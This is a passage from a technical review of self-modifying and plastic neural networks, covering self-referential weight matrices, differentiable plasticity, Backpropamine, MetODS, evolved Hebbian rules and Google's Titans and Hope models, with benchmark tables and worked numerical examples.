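The outer loop does not directly control the later matrices, and Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that self-modifications will keep serving the outer loop's training objective. But every new sequence or episode starts from W(0).

### Learning new image classes

Irie and colleagues first tested whether the matrix could learn to make useful changes to its own weights. They used an image classification task in which a network has to learn five new classes from a few labelled examples, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The images came from Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, which contains colour photographs of 100 kinds of object.

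| Test accuracy (%) | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7 | 61.4 |

The two models performed roughly equally well. HyperTransformer, a system built specifically for such tasks, did better on Mini-ImageNet, with 53.8 and 67.1 percent. Irie and colleagues considered the tie satisfactory because it showed that one self-modifying matrix could replace separate slow and fast networks. The small differences between the two models mean little, since the published error margins cover variation between test episodes but not between training runs, and with many settings some runs never did better than guessing.

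A network has little to gain from changing how it learns when the task stays the same, so the next experiment changed the task midway. The network received a stream of images from five Omniglot classes, which switched without warning to five Mini-ImageNet classes after 74 steps. At each step, it classified the current image and then received the correct label along with the next image. DeltaNet applies the same slow weights to both parts of the stream, whereas a self-referential matrix could in principle change how it learns for each part.

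After the switch, the self-referential model classified 53.3 percent of the Mini-ImageNet images correctly, compared with 50.4 percent for DeltaNet. Both scored about 21 percent on the first image of each class, which is close to guessing. The self-referential model was ahead by the second image, 46.0 percent to 43.5, and still ahead by the tenth, 58.0 to 54.8. On the Omniglot images that came first, the models scored 92.3 and 92.2 percent.

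Irie and colleagues interpret these numbers as evidence that self-reference helps a network adapt to a change of task, but the same test in reverse order makes this less certain. When Mini-ImageNet came first, before any switch, the self-referential model led by almost the same margin, 53.5 percent to 50.7. Most of its advantage therefore came from learning Mini-ImageNet better, wherever in the stream it appeared. The Omniglot results are better evidence for adaptation, because the model led by 0.1 points when Omniglot came first and 0.7 points when it came second, but the effect is small.

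Both models were hard to train on this task. In many runs, they learned to give an unused label to any new class, which raises accuracy a little, but they failed to learn from the labels that followed. Irie and colleagues found that using enough sequences per training step (a large enough batch size) mattered most for avoiding this.

### Playing several games with one set of starting weights

The third experiment used ProcGen, a collection of simple video games with computer-generated levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. Irie and colleagues trained each agent on six games at once for 300 million steps, with 200 levels per game. They trained every agent three times and tested each on three sets of 200 new levels. The agents had the same image-processing network and differed only in the module between that network and the output.

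One of them served as a control. It had the self-referential matrix but kept only the rows that produce the output, so it never changed its weights. Another used an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network that remembers through its activations. The scores combine all six games on a common scale:

| Module | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Matrix without self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
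| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |
| Self-referential matrix, reset every 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |

On new levels, the self-referential agent beat the control, which had almost the same number of trained weights, by 4.7 points. Since the standard deviations were around 2 points, this is good evidence that changing weights during play helped. The agent's 1.4-point lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the spread between runs and test sets, and DeltaNet did slightly better on the training levels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for fast weights in general than for self-reference.

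The gain over the control came mainly from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot. On the other four, the two agents' raw scores differed by less than a point. When trained on Bigfish alone, the two kinds of agent performed about equally well, and the one without self-modification scored 15.8 on new levels. After training on all six games, the agent without self-modification scored only 4.7 on new Bigfish levels, while the self-referential agent scored 9.0. The writes apparently helped by letting a single set of starting weights turn into different weights for different games.

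The last row of the table is for an agent that Irie and colleagues trained and tested with its matrix reset to W(0) after every 50 steps. In the normal version, the changes accumulated until the episode ended. With the resets, the score on new levels fell from 20.0 to 16.1, about the same as without self-modification. The matrix still rewrote itself at every step, so the benefit must have depended on changes that lasted longer than 50 steps.

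Fifty steps was also as far back as the outer loop could trace. Irie and colleagues used truncated backpropagation through time, which follows the influence of earlier writes for 50 steps and treats everything before that as given. This is possible because the delta rule adds each write to the matrix, so the outer loop can treat the sum of all older writes as a constant added to W(0). The outer loop therefore never calculated how a write affected the agent's performance more than 50 steps later, yet changes that lasted longer than that seem to have produced the gain. One plausible explanation is that ways of updating the matrix that helped over short stretches also helped over long ones. The experiment did not test this, but it shows that a network can come to rely on effects of its own writes that the outer loop never measured.

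Irie and colleagues included the resets because they were unsure whether the matrix would stay stable over whole episodes, which grow longer as an agent improves. The matrix stayed stable in these experiments, but *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a related self-referential update could amplify itself and destabilise training unless its step size was limited.

In a smaller experiment, Irie and colleagues kept DeltaNet's fast weights as a short-term memory but replaced its slow matrix with a self-referential one. They trained the resulting agent on four games in which it could see only a small area around itself, so it had to remember what it had seen. It scored 59.0 on the training levels, compared with 51.8 for a plain DeltaNet, but on new levels the two were nearly equal, at 38.5 and 38.0.

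### What self-reference lets a network compute

None of these tasks requires a self-modifying network, and Irie and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary feedforward networks can solve the main ones. A clearer difference appears in problems that require a network to track a changing state. The simplest is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, trained several kinds of network on parity and two similar tasks. One asked whether a string of a's had an even length, and the other whether a string consisted of repetitions of "abab". They trained the networks on strings shorter than 50 symbols and also tested them on strings of 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if the network gave the right answer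 after every symbol.

On the longer parity strings, the linear transformer got 0.2 percent right, DeltaNet 11.8 percent and the self-referential matrix 100 percent. On the other two tasks, the linear transformer and DeltaNet scored zero even at the lengths they had trained on, while the self-referential matrix scored 100 percent at all lengths. These are the best results from a search over many settings. Many other versions of the self-referential model were perfect on short strings but made some errors on longer ones.

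The simpler models fail on the string of a's. A linear transformer outputs a weighted average of stored values, which is the same at every step if every symbol is the same, so the model cannot distinguish odd steps from even ones. DeltaNet's memory does change with each a, but repeated writes only bring it closer to one value, so it never alternates. In a self-referential matrix, each a can also change what the next a will write, so the matrix does not have to keep moving towards the same value.

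DeltaNet's failure on parity can also be fixed without self-reference. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) traced the failure to the range of DeltaNet's write strength. They proved that no model of this general type can solve parity for strings of arbitrary length if its updates can keep or shrink what the memory holds but not reverse its sign. They then raised the maximum strength from 1 to 2, a change that Olmo Hybrid later adopted. At a strength of 2, a memory of 3 with a target of 5 jumps to 7, then back to 3, then 7 again, which is the alternation that parity needs.

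With this change, DeltaNet's score on parity rose from 0.017 to 1.000, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score on modular arithmetic, such as adding and multiplying numbers and keeping only the remainder after division, rose from 0.314 to 0.971. The slow weights stayed fixed throughout, so the 2023 results show that self-reference is sufficient for these tasks but not that it is necessary.

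A corrected DeltaNet may not be enough for some harder problems. DeltaNet's update is linear, meaning that it multiplies the memory by some numbers and adds others, all computed from the input alone. A self-referential matrix also uses its own current entries to compute these numbers, so its update is nonlinear. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that some nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that linear ones cannot, assuming that certain classes of problem differ, as most computer scientists believe. With sufficiently precise numbers, these include problems that probably have no fast parallel solution. In the paper's experiments, only nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

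Merrill and colleagues proved these results for standard nonlinear networks, not for self-referential matrices. Because the matrices also update nonlinearly, they plausibly share some of this extra power, but this is unproven. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber give formal results only for linear transformers and leave the theory of self-reference to future work. They suggest starting with self-modifying automata, simple abstract machines that can rewrite their own rules while running. The least restricted versions can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

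The same property makes these networks slow to train. With a linear update, a computer can combine the effects of the first and second tokens into a single operation while it combines those of the third and fourth, then merge the results, and so on. A million tokens take about 20 rounds. With a self-referential matrix, the computer cannot work out the effect of the fourth token until it knows the matrix produced by the third, so it must process the text in order. Irie and Gershman cite self-reference as an example of a change that makes fast weight programmers more expressive but inefficient to train. In the game experiments, the self-referential agent processed about 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the LSTM. The loss of parallel processing would matter far more on the long texts used to train language models, which helps to explain why the large models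 with delta-rule layers keep their slow weights fixed while processing text.

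## Differentiable plasticity: connections that learn how changeable to be

A self-referential matrix computes the address, content and strength of every write. A plastic network has much less control over its weight changes, because each connection changes automatically with the activity of the two units it joins. Training sets how strongly each connection responds to that activity. The idea goes back to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger.

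For years, researchers mostly used evolutionary algorithms to design plastic networks. In *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, Miconi (2016) derived the gradients for training them by backpropagation instead. In *Differentiable plasticity*, Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018) then trained plastic networks with more than two million parameters.

### A fixed part and a plastic part

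In the 2018 design, every plastic connection has two parts:

x_j(t) = tanh( Σ (w_ij + α_ij Hebb_ij(t)) x_i(t−1) )

Hebb_ij(t+1) = η x_i(t−1) x_j(t) + (1−η) Hebb_ij(t)

Here i is the sending unit, j is the receiving unit, and x is a unit's activity. The function tanh squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1. The fixed part, w, is an ordinary weight. The plastic part is a plasticity coefficient, α, times a Hebbian trace, which is a running average of the product of the two units' activities. If α is 0, the connection has only its fixed weight, and it depends entirely on recent activity if w is 0. The number η sets how quickly new activity replaces old in the trace.

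Every trace starts each episode at zero and changes at every step. Gradient descent trains w, α and η, which change only between episodes.

For example, a connection might have w = 0.2, α = 0.8 and η = 0.5. The sending unit stays at 1 throughout. The input data also hold the receiving unit at 1 for the first two steps, but at the third step its activity depends only on this connection.

| Step | Trace before | Effective weight | Receiving unit | Trace after |
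|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 (from the data) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 (from the data) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.66 (computed) | 0.71 |

Without plasticity, the receiving unit would have reached only 0.20 at the third step.

Suppose the correct output at that step is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is about −0.19 for w and −0.14 for α, so gradient descent raises both. In another episode, the data hold the receiving unit at −1 for the first two steps, and the correct output is −1. The trace is then −0.75 at the third step, and the gradients are about 0.53 for w and −0.40 for α, so gradient descent lowers w but raises α again. If the two cases are equally common, w ends up near zero while α keeps growing, and the connection becomes almost purely plastic. If the correct output were 1 in every episode, w could store it without the trace.

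In this example, the data fixed the earlier activity of the receiving unit. Normally w and α also affect that activity, which in turn affects the traces of all the unit's incoming connections. Miconi derived gradients that include these delayed effects.

One of the 2016 experiments shows how finely training can adjust plasticity. Miconi trained small networks to learn labels for two patterns and swapped the labels halfway through each episode. Gradient descent consistently produced negative coefficients on the connections from the pattern. Networks allowed only positive coefficients could learn labels that stayed the same but could not learn the swap. With a positive coefficient, a trace strengthens the activity that strengthens the trace. A negative coefficient reverses this feedback, so the trace shrinks over time and a single showing of the new label can overwrite it.

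### Patterns, characters and mazes

In the main memory test, Miconi and colleagues showed a network five random patterns, each with 1,000 elements set to 1 or −1. They then presented one of the patterns with half of its elements blank, and the network had to fill them in. After about 200 training episodes, fewer than 1 percent of the elements were wrong.

Networks without plasticity failed at this task, so the researchers reduced it to two patterns of 50 elements. An ordinary recurrent network made little progress even with 2,050 units, and an LSTM needed about 500,000 episodes to solve it imperfectly. A plastic network with 51 units brought its error below 0.01 within 2,000 episodes. The task favours plasticity, since John Hopfield had shown in 1982 that hand-designed Hebbian networks can do it. So the result is stronger evidence that gradient descent can find such a design than that plastic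 networks are better in general.

Given one example of each of five new Omniglot characters, the plastic network classified 98.3 percent of test images correctly. Matching Networks, a method specialised for classification, had scored 98.1 percent, MAML, which takes gradient steps during the episode, 98.7 percent, and SNAIL, a larger model with attention, 99.1 percent. Only the connections from the last layer of image features to the labels were plastic, which added 320 parameters to a network of about 111,000.

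The maze experiment tested learning from reward. An agent saw only the squares next to it in a 9 by 9 maze and had to find an invisible reward, which stayed in one place throughout each episode. Each time the agent found the reward, the program moved the agent to a random square, so remembering the location helped it collect more. Over 15 runs, plastic networks collected far more reward than networks without plasticity, which settled on a poor strategy.

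Networks in which all connections shared one trained α also plateaued at a low level of performance in the maze, and they were worse at completing photographs from memory than networks with a separate α for each connection. Much of the benefit evidently came from training each connection's plasticity separately.

### Backpropamine: a signal that controls plasticity

In the 2018 networks, the traces update at every step, whether or not anything useful has happened. In animal brains, chemicals such as dopamine turn plasticity up or down, and the brain itself controls their release. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, built an artificial version of this neuromodulation. Their network has an extra output, M(t), which replaces the fixed rate η:

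Hebb_ij(t+1) = Clip( Hebb_ij(t) + M(t) x_i(t−1) x_j(t) )

The Clip function keeps the trace between −1 and 1. Suppose the trace is 0.3 and both units have an activity of 1. The trace rises to 0.8 if M(t) = 0.5, stays the same if M(t) = 0, and falls to −0.2 if M(t) = −0.5. The network can therefore add the same activity to the trace, ignore it or subtract it. M(t) scales the weight changes, whereas ANML, a network for continual learning, gates activity.

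This simple neuromodulation acts only on what the units are doing at that moment, but a reward often arrives after the activity that earned it. Retroactive neuromodulation adds a second, fading record called an eligibility trace, E:

Hebb_ij(t+1) = Clip( Hebb_ij(t) + M(t) E_ij(t) )

E_ij(t+1) = (1−η) E_ij(t) + η x_i(t−1) x_j(t)

If both units are at 1 for one step and η is 0.5, E rises to 0.5, then fades to 0.25 after a step with no activity. If a reward then makes M equal to 1, the Hebbian trace grows by 0.25, so the reward strengthens the connection for earlier activity. Dopamine has a similar effect in animals if it arrives within about a second of the activity.

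Miconi and colleagues first tested the signal on a task modelled on animal learning. Each episode had four random cues, one of which was the hidden target. The network repeatedly saw two cues and said whether the target was among them, receiving a reward of 1 or −1. Both kinds of neuromodulated network learned the task, while networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity failed. When the same four simple cues appeared in every episode, networks with unmodulated plasticity also learned the task, but more slowly. The signal seems to have mattered most when the network had to memorise unfamiliar cues along with their rewards. In a version of the 2018 maze, neuromodulated networks collected more reward than unmodulated ones.

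The gains in language modelling were smaller. The researchers added plasticity to LSTMs and trained them to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with about 930,000 training words. At each model size, they compared networks with roughly equal numbers of trained parameters.

| Model | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| LSTM, 4.8 million parameters | 104.26 |
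| With unmodulated plasticity | 103.80 |
| With simple neuromodulation | 102.65 |
| With retroactive neuromodulation | 102.48 |
| LSTM, 24.2 million parameters | 62.48 |
| With simple neuromodulation | 61.44 |

Neuromodulation consistently improved the smaller model over 16 runs, but by less than 2 percent. The difference between the simple and retroactive versions could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

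The behaviour of M(t) matters more for the question of self-steering. Engineers did not specify how it should respond to reward, and its response varied among successful networks. After a positive reward, it tended to be negative in one network and positive in another. Some runs produced a strongly positive signal and then a strongly negative one. Having a single, visible number that controls plasticity makes a network easier to monitor, but it does not explain how the network learns. Miconi and colleagues could record M(t) at every step, but they left the question of how its patterns produced learning to future work.

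Later results are mixed. In *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that Hebbian plasticity suited several memory tasks, but a gradient-based rule did better when a network had to infer a numerical relationship from a few examples. In *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, Chaudhary (2025) added neuromodulated plasticity to small transformers. On a simple cue-reward task, the version without plasticity had the lowest error. On Omniglot, the Hebbian version scored 23.7 percent after only 500 training episodes, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. A better-trained image model with Hebbian memory, described in *Where to Bind Matters* (Money, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), reached 96.2 percent, only 0.3 points above the same model without that memory.

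### MetODS: writes that depend on reward and on the current weights

In Backpropamine, reward affects plasticity only if training makes M(t) respond to reward. The network also remembers through its recurrent activity. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen, 2022) describes MetODS (Meta-Optimized Dynamical Synapses), an agent whose only lasting memory within an episode is a matrix of changing weights.

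At each step, an ordinary network combines what the agent observes with its previous action and reward into a vector v. The plastic layer then repeats two operations several times:

read: σ(W v)

write: α ⊙ (v ⊗ v)

The read passes v through the current weights, and σ is tanh. The write is a Hebbian product of v with itself, with each entry multiplied (⊙) by that connection's own plasticity coefficient. The trained numbers κ and β set how much of the new and earlier results goes into the next round. The final v determines the agent's action, and the final W carries over to the next step.

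The repetition makes the writes depend on the current weights. In a simplified example with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 1, α = 0.1 and no tanh, each round uses only the newest read and adds the newest write. The first write adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 whatever the weight is, so with only one round the added term would not depend on the weight. The read returns 0.5, so the second write adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. If the weight had started at 0.8, the second write would have added 0.064.

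Chalvidal and colleagues tested MetODS on a task based on Harry Harlow's experiments with animals. Over five trials, the agent had to choose between two values, one rewarded and one penalised, while their positions changed at random. It could learn from the first trial which value to choose. A plastic layer of 20 units solved the task perfectly, and its weights changed most when the agent received a reward or penalty. Agents with only one round, or without trained plasticity coefficients, learned worse strategies.

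The next experiment placed agents in randomly generated 8 by 8 mazes with an invisible reward. The main comparison was with RL², a recurrent network that learns through its activity while its weights stay constant.

| Agent | Steps to first reward | Total reward | Total reward in larger mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 64.3 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| RL² | 16.2 | 77.7 | 28.1 |
| MetODS | 14.7 | 86.5 | 34.9 |

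Scores varied widely from maze to maze, with standard deviations of about 46 for both RL² and MetODS in the standard mazes. MetODS's lead over RL² is moderate, and RL² had already learned to explore well without changing any weights.

Chalvidal and colleagues also let the weight changes persist across five episodes while they kept changing the direction in which a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for walking. Only MetODS performed about as well in later episodes as in its first, so its earlier weight changes did not prevent new learning. All the methods had modest results on a harder benchmark, in which a robot arm had to perform kinds of tasks absent from training.

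### Evolved rules that rebuild weights from random ones

The starting weights of the networks so far mostly come from training. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, instead gave their networks new random weights in every episode and trained only the rules for changing them:

Δw_ij = η (A x_i x_j + B x_i + C x_j + D)

Every connection has its own coefficients A, B, C and D and its own learning rate η. The A term is the Hebbian product of the sending and receiving units' activity, the B term depends only on the sending unit, the C term depends only on the receiving unit, and the D term raises or lowers the weight regardless of activity. In a car-racing game, networks with only the A term failed.

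The outer loop used an evolution strategy instead of gradient descent. It tried many slightly altered sets of coefficients, scored each by how well the agent performed, and moved towards those that scored best. The agent received no reward during an episode, so its weights changed only in response to what it sensed and did.

In the racing game, the plastic network scored 872, while a network with fixed weights found by the same evolutionary method scored 711. The plastic network's image-processing layers were not plastic. In a second task, a simulated four-legged robot trained with an intact body and with damage to its right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested it with damage to its left front leg, which training had not included.

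| Body | Distance with evolved rules | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

The plastic network walked less far in the two familiar bodies but much farther in the new one. These figures are for the best solutions from a single evolutionary run, and results with the new damage varied greatly among plastic networks.

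Najarro and Risi also set a third of the robot's weights to zero for one step during an episode. Its performance dropped briefly, but within ten steps the rules had restored the pattern of weights, and the robot soon walked normally. The damage did not affect the coefficients, which contained everything that evolution had found. An outside process that edited only the weights would probably have little lasting effect on such a network. To change its behaviour permanently, the process would have to change the coefficients, which the network cannot write to or repair.

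Najarro and Risi's robot could keep walking if they stopped the updates after 30 to 80 steps, so they concluded that the rules had brought the random weights to good values by then. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) found that the weights of similar networks often do not settle. In a simulated running robot, rules that acted at every step produced weights that rose and fell with the robot's movements, and reward dropped sharply when the updates stopped. The changing weights were helping to generate the gait as well as storing what the network had learned. When the rules acted once a second instead of 20 times, the share of test runs in which the weights settled rose from 21 to 99.9 percent.

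The weights in these experiments also grew indefinitely unless their size was limited. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) prevented this by dividing the weights in each layer by the largest one. They evolved rules in simulation and transferred them to a real six-legged robot, which walked at up to 7 centimetres a second. With an LSTM or a fixed-weight network, the robot barely moved.

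### What the network controls

The designs differ in how much of the weight change the running network computes.

| Design | Computed while running | Set by the outer loop | Fixed by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable plasticity | Unit activity | w, α and η | Hebbian product, applied at every step |
| Backpropamine | Unit activity and M(t) | w, α and the weights that produce M(t) | Hebbian product and the limits on the trace |
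| MetODS | Activity that depends on reward and current weights | α, κ, β, the input and output networks, and usually the starting weights | Hebbian product and the number of rounds |
| Evolved rules | Unit activity | A, B, C, D and η for every connection | Form of the rule and random starting weights |

Backpropamine is the clearest case of self-steering among them, because the network has a separate output used only to control its own learning. But this output, M(t), controls only when and how strongly connections change, while the Hebbian product determines what they store.

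In a Hebbian write, the key is the activity of the sending units and the value is the activity of the receiving units. Irie and colleagues describe these patterns as "hard-coded" to a layer's inputs and outputs. The layer therefore needs no extra parameters to produce them, but it cannot store a value that differs from its output. If a unit outputs 0.66 for an input of 1, the Hebbian product stores 0.66, and storing 0.9 would require changing the output too. A self-referential matrix produces its output, key and query with separate rows, so it can output one value and store another.

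A variant of MetODS suggests that this freedom is useful. The agent performed considerably better in mazes when Chalvidal and colleagues passed one of the two vectors through a trained matrix before the write. The Hebbian memory of Money and colleagues computes both its keys and values with trained matrices, which makes it close to a linear transformer. But those matrices, and the plasticity coefficients in all of these designs, stay constant while the network runs, unlike a self-referential matrix.

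## Self-modifying Titans and Hope: self-written updates in language models

A self-referential matrix can change how it learns, but it has to process its input one token at a time. In 2025, Google researchers designed Hope, a language model that rewrites the parts of itself that produce keys, values and write strengths but still trains largely in parallel. Hope builds on Titans, an earlier Google design.

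### Titans, a memory that trains while the model reads

A delta-rule layer stores its associations in a single matrix. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, used a small neural network instead. Slow weights turn each token into a key and a value, and the memory takes a gradient step on its error in returning that value for that key. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise", because it is large when the token differs from what came before. What follows a surprising moment can matter too, so they added momentum, which carries part of each change over to the next:

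S(t) = μ(t) S(t−1) − η(t) ∇ℓ(M(t−1))

M(t) = M(t−1) + S(t)

M stands for the memory's weights, ℓ for its error on the current key and value, η for the learning rate and μ for the share of the last change that carries over. The network computes η and μ from the current token. If μ is 0.5 and a surprising token changes a weight by 1, the weight changes by another 0.5 and then 0.25 over the next two tokens, even if their gradients are zero. The memory also has a decay term that lets old content fade.

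A full Titans model combines this memory with limited-window attention and trained parameters that do not depend on the input. Behrouz and colleagues reported that it handled contexts of more than two million tokens and found facts hidden in long texts more accurately than the models they compared it with.

Independent tests gave mixed results. In *Titans Revisited* (2025), Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt the model because no public code existed. On a film recommendation task, adding the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first, from 0.34 to 0.44. BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model, scored 0.45. *On Memory* (2025) tested Titans memories in world models, which predict how a scene will change, and found they did worse than the baseline on most measures of image reconstruction.

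Di Nepi and colleagues also froze everything except the memory, which kept learning from new text. Performance barely changed for 50 passes through the data and then slowly got worse. They suggest that as the memory changed, the frozen weights that compute keys and values may no longer have suited it. In self-modifying Titans, most of those weights change too.

### Memories that produce their own targets

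Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each with its own update speed. On this view, pretraining is a very slow process of the same kind as learning from a text in context. Their self-modifying layer replaces most of the slow weights in Titans with memories that change as the model reads:

k(t) = M_k(x(t)), v(t) = M_v(x(t)), η(t) = M_η(x(t)), α(t) = M_α(x(t))

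q(t) = W_q x(t), y(t) = M_mem(q(t))

Separate memories produce the key, the value, the learning rate η and the retention α, which sets how much of the old content is kept. M_mem stores the content that the layer reads out. These equations use the state of each memory after the previous token.

The layer then computes a training target for each memory by applying that memory to v(t). With □ standing for any of the memories:

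v̂_□(t) = M_□(v(t))

M_□(t) = M_□(t−1) (α(t) I − η(t) k(t) ⊗ k(t)) − η(t) ∇ℓ_□

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and ℓ_□ is half the squared difference between the memory's response to the key and its target. Behrouz and colleagues call this rule Delta Gradient Descent. If a memory is a single matrix, the rule becomes:

M_□(t) = α(t) M_□(t−1) + η(t) (v̂_□(t) − 2 M_□(t−1) k(t)) ⊗ k(t)

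This resembles the delta rule with decay, but it subtracts the old value twice, once in the bracket of the general formula and once in the gradient. So with a key of length 1, a constant target and no decay, repeated small writes bring the stored value to half the target.

Suppose the input is (1, 0), the key is also (1, 0), the value is (0, 1), η is 0.5 and α is 1. Each memory's target is then its own current response to (0, 1):

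| Memory | Response to (1, 0) before | Target | Response to (1, 0) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Value | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Retention | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If the same token comes next, the layer will write a different value under a different key, at a lower learning rate, whereas DeltaNet would reuse the same key, value and learning rate.

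The 2022 matrix of Irie and colleagues worked in much the same way, with an analyser-query where Hope uses v(t). Hope's memories are more flexible because each is a two-layer network instead of a matrix. However, Peng and colleagues point out that *Nested Learning* derives the update explicitly only for single-matrix memories.

Several things stay outside this loop. The query projection W_q is a slow weight matrix, and the outer loop trains the starting state of every memory across all sequences. The paper is inconsistent about the query. Its text describes W_q as the only projection that does not adapt, but its update formula also lists a query memory, which one experiment removes. Engineers also fixed the loss and the form of the update. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes Hope as having "infinite, looped learning levels", but every level uses the same rule, and the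 network can change the numbers that go into that rule but cannot replace it.

### Chunks make training parallel and delay self-reference

Under these equations, the first token must change M_k before the second token's key can be calculated. Behrouz and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text into chunks. They compute all the keys, values, learning rates, retention values, targets and gradients in a chunk from the memories at the end of the previous chunk. The writes still accumulate in order, but a write cannot affect what later tokens in the same chunk write.

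If chunks are 100 tokens long, the first token's write cannot influence any key before token 101's. If the chunk were as long as the text, every key and learning rate would come from the trained starting states, and there would be no self-reference. Chunk length therefore determines how self-referential the model is in practice. Hope uses one chunk length for the content memory and another for the rest.

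The delay may reduce accuracy only slightly. Peng and colleagues varied the chunk length in VisionHOPE, an image model that uses Hope's self-modifying part. With immediate self-reference, where each chunk is one token long, a small version of the model classified 82.4 percent of images correctly. With chunks of 14 tokens, it classified 82.3 percent correctly and ran 2.86 times as fast.

### The continuum memory

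Transformers store much of their lasting knowledge in feedforward blocks, whose weights normally stay fixed after training. Hope passes the output of its self-modifying layer, o(t), through a chain of such blocks that continue to learn at different speeds:

y(t) = MLP_n( … MLP_2(MLP_1(o(t))) … )

After every C_j tokens, block j updates its weights θ_j:

θ_j ← θ_j − Σ η_j ∇L

The sum covers the last C_j tokens, and L is the loss for the task, which in language modelling is the error in predicting the next token. One block might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. The first adapts sooner but overwrites its contents sooner, so the second may still hold what the first has lost. Behrouz and colleagues call this chain a continuum memory system. In one variant, each faster block periodically resets to a starting state that the next slower level has trained.

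The network steers its own training less in the continuum memory than in the self-modifying layer. The continuum memory's targets come from the text, and engineers chose its loss, as in the model of Tandon and colleagues. In the self-modifying layer, the network's own memories produce the targets.

### How Hope performed

Behrouz and colleagues trained language models from scratch at two sizes: 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and average accuracy on eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning. Transformer++ is an updated transformer, and Samba combines attention with recurrent layers.

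| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M (%) | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 24.18 | 50.1 | 17.92 | 53.4 |
| DeltaNet | 24.52 | 49.6 | 18.62 | 51.4 |
| RWKV-7 (recurrent) | 23.75 | 50.6 | 18.44 | 55.3 |
| Samba | 21.07 | 51.5 | 16.15 | 54.5 |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7 | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 18.68 | 52.3 | 14.39 | 58.0 |

Hope scored best at both sizes, and its accuracy lead over Titans grew from 0.6 to 1.2 points. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both are much smaller than the large models with delta-rule layers.

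Transformers remained much better at exact recall. In one test, the model had to find the right item among several similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens. The transformer succeeded 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for Hope and 8.2 percent for Titans. But Hope found a simple pass-key in texts of that length 100 percent of the time, compared with 79.8 percent for the transformer.

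Hope also scored 100 percent on parity and the other state-tracking tasks that the self-referential matrix had solved in 2023. Self-reference may not be the reason, because Hope's update subtracts twice, which can reverse the sign of what a memory holds. With η and α at 1 and a constant target of 5, a stored 3 becomes 2 (−3 + 5), then 3, then 2 again. This kind of alternation let DeltaNet solve parity with fixed slow weights.

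### Which part produced the gains

Hope differs from Titans in both its self-modifying layer and its continuum memory, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of either component. Behrouz and colleagues also removed or changed one component at a time. When a projection is fixed, only the outer loop trains it, and it stays constant while the model reads.

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
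|---|---|---|
| Full Hope | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Without continuum memory | 13.04 | 57.3 |
| Key projection fixed | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Value projection fixed | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Query projection fixed | 12.19 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary gradient descent instead of Delta Gradient Descent | 13.41 | 56.5 |
| Without momentum | 13.58 | 56.9 |
| Without weight decay | 13.71 | 57.2 |

Fixing the key or value projection hurt language modelling more than removing the continuum memory did, so most of the measured benefit there came from the self-modifying part. Fixing the query projection made little difference to perplexity, which supports leaving it outside the self-modifying loop. But removing momentum or weight decay, both ordinary optimizer features, worsened perplexity about as much as fixing the key projection. The results include no measure of variation between training runs.

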